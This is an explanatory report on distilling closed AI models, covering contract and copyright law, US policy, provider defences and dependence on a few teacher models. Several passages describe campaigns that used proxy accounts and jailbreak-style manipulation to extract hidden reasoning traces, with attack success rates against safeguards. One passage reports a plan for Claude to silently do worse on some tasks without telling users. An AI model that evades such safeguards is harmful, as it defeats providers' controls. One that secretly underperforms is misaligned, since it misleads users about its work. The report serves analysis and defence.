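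The contracts' wording supports Hartford on this point, even if the stranger is an OpenAI customer. OpenAI defines output as the response to a customer's own input and excludes responses generated for other users. Read literally, the ban does not cover a caption that somebody else requested. Anthropic's commercial terms and Google's API terms restrict what customers do with the service, and the stranger did not use the service to get the caption. Gudibande and colleagues got most of their ChatGPT data from outputs that other people had requested.

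A company that paid an account holder to collect the data would find it harder to defend itself by saying it was not a party to the contract, because courts can hold an outsider liable for inducing a breach.

A dataset licence can pass on only the rights the publisher has. The researcher probably does not own the harbour photograph, so a permissive licence on the dataset does not entitle anyone to copy it. Publishers can also add restrictions. Taori and colleagues released Alpaca's data for non-commercial use only, and gave OpenAI's ban on competing models as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research.

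Companies have further reasons to avoid training on another company's model outputs. OpenAI promises in its *Service terms* (2026) to cover an API customer's costs if someone claims that an output infringes their intellectual property. The promise does not apply if the customer modifies the output or combines it with another company's products, and training another company's model probably counts as one or the other. Someone who obtains outputs without being a customer has no such protection, because OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer who breaks the training ban must cover Anthropic's costs if a third party sues over it.

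A company that uses OpenAI's models elsewhere in its business also risks losing access to them in a dispute. Even if it won the legal argument about the dataset, it might be worse off than if it had used captions from an open-weight model.

### Copyright in machine-written text

Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that training on a model's outputs does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. The argument starts from the rule that copyright requires a human author, which a US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. By March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. If no person wrote a model's output, nobody holds copyright in it, so copying it does not infringe copyright.

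Karim then argues that distillation reproduces a model's behaviour, not its text. Copyright does not protect ideas, systems or methods of operation. In *Lotus v. Borland*, for example, a US court refused to protect the menu structure of a spreadsheet program.

The first step is the stronger one, because developers who distil a closed model do copy its text. They store every answer and train on it word for word. If copyright protected the answers, a developer would need a defence even though the student model learns only patterns from them. One such defence is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.

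The first step also has limits, because *Thaler* concerned an image that the applicant attributed to a machine alone. Where people have rewritten captions, as they did for the 70,000 corrected ones in Zeng and colleagues' dataset, copyright may protect the human contribution. It may also protect a person's creative selection and arrangement of captions in a dataset.

A model's answer may also contain someone else's copyrighted work, such as a passage from a novel. OpenAI warns customers that code from its models may be subject to third-party licences. An answer may therefore not be free to use even if the provider holds no copyright in it.

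OpenAI's terms allow for this uncertainty by transferring to the customer the company's rights in the output, "if any". If OpenAI has no such rights, owning a caption mainly means that OpenAI will not claim it. The owner cannot use copyright to stop others from copying the caption, and a non-commercial licence on the captions may have little force against a third party who ignores it.

### Trade secrets and computer access

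Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Whether it covers systematically extracted outputs is a "novel question", according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security.

Ordinary answers seem unlikely to qualify as trade secrets, because providers sell them to anyone who pays. Anthropic's terms class outputs as the customer's confidential information, not Anthropic's. A trade secret claim over hidden reasoning traces would be stronger, because providers try to keep these secret and a developer who tricks the model into revealing them has obtained something that was not for sale.

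Not all legal commentators side with the providers. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, a commentary from the intellectual-property blog IPKat, sees no obvious reason to give special treatment to people who probe a public AI service with prompts.

According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, is a more direct fit for developers who open accounts with false credentials. It is a poor fit for customers who use accounts opened under their real names for a forbidden purpose, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break this law merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. A research group that bought captions under its own name would therefore face little risk of liability under the Act, even if the group broke OpenAI's terms.

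No court appears to have decided whether training on a closed model's outputs without permission is unlawful. One reason may be that OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private, although both companies can still ask a court to order someone to stop misusing a service. Another reason may be that the developers they accuse most often are in China, where a US judgment would be hard to enforce.

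Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress in May 2025 to make intentional distillation a crime when it violates a provider's terms of service. Such a law would give private companies unusual power, because each provider could widen the offence by rewriting its terms.

### US policy in 2026

The US government took up the issue in April 2026, two months after Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. House members introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April, The Next Web reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

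The bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract the capabilities of US models and publish a list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It would also authorise sanctions against them. OpenAI was still expressing support for such legislation in November, so Congress had probably not enacted the bill by then.

On 23 April, the day after the committee vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling US frontier models on an industrial scale. According to Asia Times, he said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking", or bypassing the models' restrictions. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the foreign entities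 accountable.

NSTM-4 instructs government agencies but does not make distillation illegal. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, calls for further measures that specify how the government will hold offenders accountable and that address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

According to Government Executive (2026), a presidential memorandum issued in June directs senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying.

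Just Security's article on imposing costs sets out how sanctions could work in three phases:

1. The Commerce Department would add DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to its Entity List, which would require suppliers to get a licence before sending them US-controlled technology. The department would normally refuse.
2. The president would declare a national emergency over the foreign misappropriation of US AI capabilities. The government could then stop US cloud companies from renting the three companies computing power for training, and sanction the people and proxy services involved.
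3. If the companies continued, the government would freeze their US assets and cut them off from business with Americans.

At each phase, the government would state what the companies had to do to have the restrictions lifted.

For the first phase, the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. It would not have to show that a provider owns its outputs or that they are trade secrets. This makes the Entity List practical, but much of the public evidence comes from providers that compete with the accused companies, and no court would have to test that evidence before a company is listed.

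Sanctions may also work poorly. Just Security cites evidence that Chinese companies already on the list have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before.

These measures are aimed at foreign companies and would not affect a European or American university that trains on GPT-4V's captions.

### The dispute over fairness

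Providers defend the restrictions partly by pointing to the billions of dollars they spend on training, which they hope to recover from subscriptions and API fees. Just Security argues that this business depends on keeping the resulting capabilities proprietary. On this view, a rival that distils a model and gives the copy away would make the original developer subsidise the rest of the market.

The second argument is safety. Anthropic explains its restriction by citing its investment in testing, monitoring and several layers of safeguards, which a student model may not inherit.

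The investment argument explains the contracts better than the safety argument does. OpenAI's training clause restricts competing models, while its other policies deal with harmful uses. Under the clause, a customer may not train a competitor but may train a single-purpose classifier if it stays private, regardless of how carefully either is developed. Anthropic's broader rule requires customers to ask permission for any training, which fits its safety argument better because the company could in principle refuse dangerous projects and approve the rest.

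Critics reply that the same companies built their models on other people's work without asking. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of fraudulent accounts* contrasts Anthropic's complaint with its own record. Anthropic won a ruling that its training on copyrighted material was fair use, but agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated authors' works.

Authors hold copyright in their books, while providers probably hold none in their models' answers, so the authors had a stronger ownership claim over the training material. But the authors had no contract with Anthropic, whereas a customer who distils Claude has agreed not to, and using false names or proxy accounts makes the breach worse. The critics' comparison is strongest when someone who never agreed to those terms trains on a published dataset of Claude's answers.

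Some terms also favor the provider. Unless individual users opt out, OpenAI may train on what they write and the answers they receive, but they may not train a competing model on those answers. Google uses prompts and answers from its free API service similarly, except in Europe. The imbalance is smaller for paying businesses. Anthropic may not train on its commercial customers' data, and OpenAI needs its business customers' explicit agreement to train on theirs.

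In September 2026 Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, called for American open-weight laboratories to distil proprietary models too. Under the current terms, these laboratories would need the providers' permission or have to rely on data published by others. They have more to lose than their Chinese rivals because a provider can far more easily take an American company to arbitration or court. Letting them distil would remove that disadvantage, but providers would face more competition from models trained on their own models' outputs.

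## Technical limits on access to outputs

A contract does little to restrain a developer who signs it under a false name or works where no court will enforce it. Providers therefore also try to keep outputs from becoming training data. They turn away customers from some countries, check identities, close accounts, hide their models' reasoning, and screen requests and responses with classifiers. Nearly all the figures on how well these measures work come from the providers.

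### Country bans, identity checks and closed accounts

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. The ban is based on location and ownership, so it excludes a Chinese hospital that wants help with paperwork as well as a rival laboratory.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had got round the ban with the help of commercial services that resell access. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

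| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the laboratories with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The announcement describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. None of the three laboratories appears to have replied publicly.

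The volumes alone are weak evidence of distillation. They average about 690 exchanges per account, which an honest developer could easily reach in a day. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a quarter of the number of images that ALLaVA used GPT-4V to describe. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts that all concern the same valuable skill. These patterns can also mislead, because honest researchers ask models to label images for datasets too, and the Frontier Model Forum lists such requests among the common methods of unauthorised distillation.

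After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters had used these accounts most. Honest students, researchers and small companies use them too, so they must do more than large corporate customers to prove they are legitimate.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that by October Anthropic had closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the first attempt. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace rose sharply over the summer. Neither article gives the number of accounts closed by mistake.

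### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its models' reasoning, whereas Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to API customers in encrypted blocks. Customers cannot read these blocks, but send them back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. According to Anthropic's documentation, they pay the same rate for the hidden text as for the answer.

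Like OpenAI's experiment, an Anthropic test that 许 describes found that full traces were better training data than summaries. A student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

Keeping the traces hidden is difficult. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation to extract protected reasoning that the company first observed in early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. On 24 and 25 July alone, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. That figure counts attempts rather than successful extractions, and it averages about four per user, too few for a limit on individual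 accounts to catch. OpenAI's own judgement is that people connected with Moonshot AI were at the core of the operation.

On 20 November, OpenAI said it had responded by training its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, using previously successful attacks as examples. Classifiers also screen requests and responses. The API now ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if anyone changes an earlier message.

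OpenAI then tested the defences with six AI models playing the attacker. They had only the information that an outside customer would have, and could change tactics after each response. 日本時事新聞 gives these average success rates:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

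The columns differ in both the model and the safeguards, so the test does not show which mattered more. An average can also obscure one attacker's higher success rate. If all six attackers counted equally, one could have succeeded 1.2% of the time while the other five always failed. A real operation would use whatever worked best.

Even so, the drop in the success rate from 54% to 0.2% raises the number of attempts an attacker needs per trace from about two to about 500. The s1 paper reported good results from only 1,000 traces, which would now take around 500,000 attempts. That is a small fraction of the exchanges Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, so the safeguards work only if OpenAI also closes attackers' accounts before they can make that many attempts.

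Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a similar improvement, saying that early evidence suggests the company's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to the company's statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It can only include extraction that Anthropic knows about. According to 日本時事新聞, it also covers only Anthropic's own platform, although cloud companies sell access to Claude too.

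These defences do not protect image captions or grades, because the customer has to receive them in readable form. A group buying 100,000 captions today would have to worry about the provider's terms and account monitoring, but not about hidden reasoning.

### Altering the text to spoil it for training

Researchers have also looked for ways to let customers read a trace while making it bad training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher picks each word. Training a student on a word shifts the student's parameters slightly, which raises or lowers its loss on a set of problems. The method makes the teacher favour words that would raise this loss, as long as they still make sense in the text.

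The provider doesn't know who the student will be, so it uses a stand-in student with parameters $\theta$. Calculating the effect of every possible next word directly would take a separate gradient for each word in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a symmetry. For small steps, the effect on the loss of training on a word $v$ is proportional to the change in the log-probability of $v$ when the parameters move in the direction $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$, which raises the loss. Two copies of the stand-in, moved slightly in opposite directions, therefore give the effect for all the words at once:

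$$\Delta_v=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(v)-\log p_{\theta-\epsilon g}(v)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $p$ is a copy's probability for the word and $\epsilon$ is a small number. If $q(v)$ is the teacher's normal probability and $\tau$ the sampling temperature, the teacher draws the next word with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log q(v)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta_v\right)$$

The provider sets the strength of the defence with $\lambda$. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "kitchen" a probability of 0.02 after "The ship sailed into the". At temperature 1, if $\lambda\Delta_v$ is 1 for "kitchen" and 0 for the other two words, this probability rises to 0.05. If $\lambda$ is four times as large, it rises to 0.53, so the teacher completes the sentence with a nonsensical word more than half the time.

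Savani and colleagues tested the defence with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in for the student, and a Llama model as the actual student. Without the defence, the teacher scored 72% on MMLU exam questions, and a student trained on its traces scored up to 52%. With it, the teacher's score fell by about 4 points and the student's fell to as low as 40%. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature until its score dropped by the same amount left the student at about 52%.

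A four-point drop in accuracy is a large loss for honest users, who would get wrong answers 32% of the time instead of 28%, an increase of one-seventh. A provider could apply the defence only to suspicious accounts, but the defence would then depend on the same imperfect detection as account closures.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) object in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that antidistillation sampling often produces unnatural or incoherent text at settings strong enough to work. In their method, the teacher writes its trace normally, and a second language model rewrites the trace before the customer sees it. The rewritten trace must keep the correct answer and be coherent.

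Another model proposes several candidate instructions for the rewriting model. The researchers train stand-in student models on traces rewritten under each instruction, measure how much accuracy the students lose, and use the results to prompt the next round of candidates. The best instructions cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, apparently because they learned the spoiled reasoning more thoroughly. The same technique can plant a hidden mark that later identifies the teacher, as fingerprinting does.

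In these figures, rewriting the traces does not reduce accuracy for honest users, but accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct. A customer who reads the trace to check the model's working or learn from it would get a version that a second model had deliberately made less useful to learn from. The provider also has to pay to rewrite every response.

Both results come from students that trained on whatever they received. *The Distillation Game* tested several leading defences on two sets of maths problems against students that adapted to them. The adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability, and compute-intensive defences lost much of their advantage over a simple one. A developer with the resources to run thousands of accounts would surely adapt, so the adaptive tests are a better guide to how the defences would perform in practice.

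Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that it alters traces in these ways, but Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for distillation without making Claude worse for legitimate customers.

### Effects on legitimate work

The best-documented drawback affects developers who edit conversations. Long-running agents accumulate more text than a model can handle well, so developers often replace old messages with a summary, shorten search results or change the list of available tools. On OpenAI's newest models, any such change discards the reasoning that came after it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's documentation warns that the model then has to work things out again, which takes more time and money and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add only to the end of a conversation, or to shorten it with OpenAI's tool,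 which keeps the later reasoning.

Anthropic has a similar check, and its page *Preserved thinking* explains that developers can choose whether an edited conversation causes an error or only loses the affected reasoning. The check at first applied by default only to accounts created from 31 August 2026, but it applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Moving a conversation from one of these models to an older one also removes the newer model's reasoning, which makes it harder to use an expensive model for the difficult steps and a cheap one for the rest.

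Classifiers sometimes block honest requests too. 许 reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its extraction classifier below 0.1%. Suppose it wrongly blocks exactly 0.1% of honest requests, independently of one another. An agent that makes 200 requests in the course of a job then has a probability of

$$1-0.999^{200}\approx 0.18$$

of running into at least one wrongful block. A low rate also doesn't mean that nearly everyone who is blocked is guilty. If one request in 1,000 is a real extraction attempt and the classifier catches all of them, about half of the blocked requests are honest.

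Most developers would probably never notice the false positives, but someone who studies how models reason, and so asks about reasoning all day, could encounter them constantly. Anthropic reduces the usage limits of accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so users pay for legitimate requests that these safeguards block by mistake.

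Silent safeguards are harder to deal with than error messages. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would be less effective at helping to develop competing models, and that users would not be told when this happened. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. A researcher measuring how well Claude does such work could record too low a score and have no way of knowing. Anthropic says its interventions against distillation itself are visible.

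There is less evidence that withholding the full trace makes it harder to understand why a model answered as it did. O'Shei objects that customers need the full trace to spot a failing agent. This is plausible, but O'Shei gives no example and concedes that traces are not always reliable. Customers still see a summary, and nobody seems to have tested whether people catch fewer failures with a summary than with the full trace.

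There are also no documented cases of researchers losing access because a provider mistook their work for unauthorised distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls distillation from closed models a long-standing grey area. It says that the institute trained its Olmo models partly on closed models' outputs and that Elon Musk's xAI distilled OpenAI's models. It also suggests that providers were not known to restrict corporate accounts before the recent Chinese cases. Western developers have apparently had more reason to worry about the wording of the terms than about their enforcement, though this could change now that OpenAI and Anthropic are closing thousands of accounts.

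Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described the underlying problem as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use, and said that companies' success at prevention had been mixed. The companies reply that prevention burdens them too. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic from distillers, and that doing nothing would have been easier. It admits that the new checks forced some developers to update their software and that its classifiers block a few honest requests. A new OpenAI rule requires services that resell direct access to its models to get its approval, but exempts companies that only build the models into their own applications.

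Both companies also defend the restrictions on safety grounds. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Zhipu of distilling the hacking skills of leading US models, and wants other providers to adopt similar defences because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. If the threat is as serious as the companies say, some inconvenience to honest customers is reasonable, but customers need to know how much to expect. Anthropic has at least published an upper limit for its false-positive rate, whereas OpenAI's November document, according to 日本時事新聞, gives no figure for the honest requests the company blocks.

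## Dependence on a few providers

When OpenAI withdraws a model or restricts access to it, this also affects people who were never OpenAI customers, because OpenAI's models generated much of the public training data that other developers share.

### Which models wrote the public datasets

The broadest count comes from Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. They traced the origins of 3,717 public text datasets for post-training, and recorded which models had generated the synthetic ones. These were the five most common:

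| Model | Developer | Share of synthetic text datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, version unspecified | OpenAI | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14.4% |
| BART | Facebook | 10.1% |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI | 4.9% |

OpenAI's four entries add up to 42.6%. Its true share could be lower, since a dataset that used both ChatGPT and GPT-4 may appear twice, or higher, since OpenAI also has models outside the top five. Each dataset counts equally, whether it has a thousand examples or a million.

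The count also stops in 2024, before open-weight reasoning models became common teachers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, still relied on GPT-4o for instructions and maths solutions and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Python programs. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) instead used the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate its tasks and worked examples. OpenAI's share of new datasets is therefore probably smaller now, but nobody seems to have repeated the count.

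Some of the concentration has moved to Alibaba. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. These figures don't measure which models' outputs developers use as training data.

Claims about single models need checking too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, write that proprietary models generated 99.8% of the "high-quality knowledge" data behind LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-OneVision*, do give the figure of 99.8%, but as the share of the data that was synthetic, whatever produced it. Most of it came from an open-weight model:

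| Part of the data | Examples | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed captions | 3.5 million | LLaVA-NeXT-34B, an open-weight model |
| Images of text, for reading practice | 1.1 million | Mostly a program that renders text as pictures |
| Text-only instructions | 143,000 | GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the answers |
| Detailed captions in Chinese | 92,000 | GPT-4V |

By this breakdown, closed models directly generated about 5% of the data. Their indirect influence was larger, because LLaVA-NeXT had been trained on GPT-4V's captions, including those in ShareGPT4V.

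Closed models also played a bigger part in the next stage of training. The 3.2 million single-image fine-tuning examples include LLaVA's original 158,000 examples, 91,000 from ShareGPT4V, 70,000 from ALLaVA and 57,000 from a successor to ShareGPT4V made with GPT-4o. These four collections alone make up about 12% of the total. Li and colleagues say that GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini typically wrote the free-form answers in their data, while the short, fixed answers came from academic datasets. LLaVA-OneVision therefore learned to write long answers largely from closed models, which supplied a small part of its data.

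### Withdrawal, silent changes and price

OpenAI opened GPT-4V to developers as a preview on 6 November 2023. In June 2024 it announced that it would withdraw the preview, and it did so on 6 December 2024, 13 months after opening it. OpenAI had already withdrawn text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher, in January 2024, less than a year after Alpaca appeared. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Tulu 3's teachers, in October 2025.

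The captions that researchers saved from GPT-4V are still available, so anyone can train a new student on them. But nobody can use the original model to caption more images, or to find out whether a different prompt would have stopped it from writing "the image captures" so often. Its error rate is also harder to measure, because it can no longer be tested on new images.

A model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI has used the name ChatGPT for several models, so a paper that credits only "ChatGPT" does not identify its teacher model. "ChatGPT" is the largest category in the count by Longpre and colleagues. *Tulu 3* names a dated version, GPT-4o-2024-08-06, for most of its persona-based data. Even a dated version runs inside a service whose hidden instructions and filters may change. A provider may also have reasons not to tell users about a change. Anthropic, for example, planned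 to make Claude Fable 5 less helpful with some work on competing models without telling users.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises researchers to start with small, open models partly for this reason. Replicating a finding that depends on a language model means running the same task again, which a researcher who has downloaded the weights can do for as long as the hardware lasts.

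They also warn that prices could rise. OpenAI has lost billions of dollars a year, and its investors may hope that customers will come to depend on its models and then pay more for the same access. The price of image captions initially fell. Suppose one caption takes 1,000 input tokens, including the image, and 200 output tokens. At OpenAI's list prices, 100,000 captions would have cost about $1,600 with GPT-4V in late 2023 and $450 with GPT-4o in August 2024. A university group could afford either. But 100 million captions would cost $450,000 even at the lower price, and doubling that price could end the project.

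Switching to a cheaper teacher model may not remove the need for the expensive one. *Negative Matters* (2025) used DeepSeek-V2 alongside GPT-4o to save money when generating 180 million tokens of data to train a text-embedding model. DeepSeek-V2 was less creative at inventing tasks and tended to repeat itself when writing negative samples, which are texts that look relevant to a query but are not. GPT-4o therefore invented all the tasks and wrote a first batch of samples, which DeepSeek-V2 then received as examples. Using both models lowered the cost, but the project still depended on OpenAI.

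### The teacher's skills as a soft ceiling

A student will struggle to learn from a teacher's text what the teacher can't do. Cho, Madotto and colleagues (2025), in *PerceptionLM*, measured how quickly this problem appears. They generated about 66 million synthetic examples with open models, trained vision-language models of several sizes, and related the error rate on each kind of test to the amount of computation $C$:

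$$\text{error}\propto C^{\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ was −0.15 for ordinary questions about videos, such as what is happening in a scene, and −0.03 for harder questions about fine details of an action, its timing, or events in a long video. Ten times the computation would therefore cut the error by 29% on ordinary questions and 7% on hard ones. If the trend continued, halving the error would take about 100 times the computation for ordinary questions and about ten billion times for hard ones.

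Cho and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for the hard questions may have been missing from the data used to build their captioning pipeline. Their result shows that buying more text from the same teacher model can be a poor way to teach a skill the teacher lacks. It does not show where the limit would lie for a model trained on the outputs of GPT-4o or Gemini, because a stronger teacher might have supplied some of the missing knowledge.

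A student model can surpass its teacher because it can also learn from other sources, such as human corrections or rewards for solving problems. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert credits much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus inside the company. A rival with only the public interface would find it harder to do the same, but he does not rule it out.

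### Shared errors

Developers often guard against mistakes by asking several models and taking the majority answer. This works much less well if the models learned from the same teacher.

Take three students that each answer 16% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, which was GPT-4V's error rate in ALLaVA's small manual check. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two students err or when all three do:

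$$3\times 0.16^2\times 0.84+0.16^3\approx 0.069$$

A majority vote among three students reduces the error rate from 16% to 6.9% if their errors are independent. If all three inherited exactly the same errors, they would always agree, and the majority would still be wrong 16% of the time. The vote would then add cost and false confidence, because agreement among three models looks like confirmation.

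Real students probably fall between these cases. Suppose that all three repeat the teacher's mistake on 8% of questions and err independently on the rest, so that each is wrong on 16% of questions overall. The majority is then wrong about 10% of the time. Adding more students of the same teacher can never bring this below 8%, whereas if all errors were independent, a majority of five students would be wrong only 3.2% of the time. A developer who wants a useful second opinion should therefore look for a model with a different teacher before adding another student of the same one. This is difficult because few developers say which models generated their training data.

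Faults also spread when datasets borrow from one another. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang et al., 2026) followed the sources of 83 widely used text datasets back through papers and documentation, and found a network of 430 datasets joined by 971 links, each meaning that one dataset contributed to another. The chains of borrowing are deepest among mathematics datasets. The MATH competition problems contribute to 19 other datasets, and NuminaMath, which was itself built from earlier collections, contributes to 13.

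One of the 83 datasets, open-instruct-v1, includes Self-Instruct's data more than once, through different sources, and 46% of its examples are redundant exact copies. Many of Self-Instruct's answers were wrong, so a student model that uses open-instruct-v1 trains on GPT-3's mistakes more than once.

Borrowing can also spread test questions. Another dataset, Caco-1.3M, contains 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a set of olympiad questions. Its developers never added Omni-Math directly, but the problems came in through the dataset's sources. Of the 83 datasets, 19 contained questions from at least one benchmark. Several student models could therefore do well on the same test because they had trained on its questions, and comparing the models with each other would not reveal this.

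### Telling progress from copying

Suppose a research group trains a vision-language model with a new image encoder on captions from the latest closed model, and it beats last year's best open model. The improvement may come from the encoder or from a better teacher, the model that wrote the captions. Cho and colleagues argue that reliance on closed teachers makes these explanations hard to separate across the field. They add a third possibility, that the teacher trained on the benchmark's questions or on private data collected to resemble them. Outsiders cannot check this because the provider does not publish its training data.

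Their second concern is that training on a closed model's outputs hides what the field still doesn't know how to do. If the closed model supplies good answers about long videos, researchers may not notice that their own training methods fail on long videos without it.

The objection is strongest against claims based on a model's final score. Controlled experiments avoid much of the problem. ShareGPT4V, for example, isolated the effect of GPT-4V's captions by changing nothing else in LLaVA-1.5's training data. Researchers could also fairly compare two encoders trained on identical captions, even if nobody knew how GPT-4V had learned to write them. Neither experiment would show how the student might have reached the same level without a closed teacher, which is what Cho and colleagues most want to know.

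### How much Chinese models owe to American teachers

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

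In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training data in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used plans from GPT-4o to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

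The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it improved China's leading models. A US official familiar with talks between the two governments in July told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has a reason to promote its own account.

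The most widely quoted estimate of the volume is Lambert's. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories, and arrived at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Applying the same assumption to each laboratory gives these totals:

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|
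| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |

CNAS compares Lambert's total with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and argues that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The laboratories' shares were also far from equal. DeepSeek's share is smaller than R1's fine-tuning data, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. MiniMax's share is 20 to 50 times as large as R1's data, so any substantial benefit is more likely to be MiniMax's.

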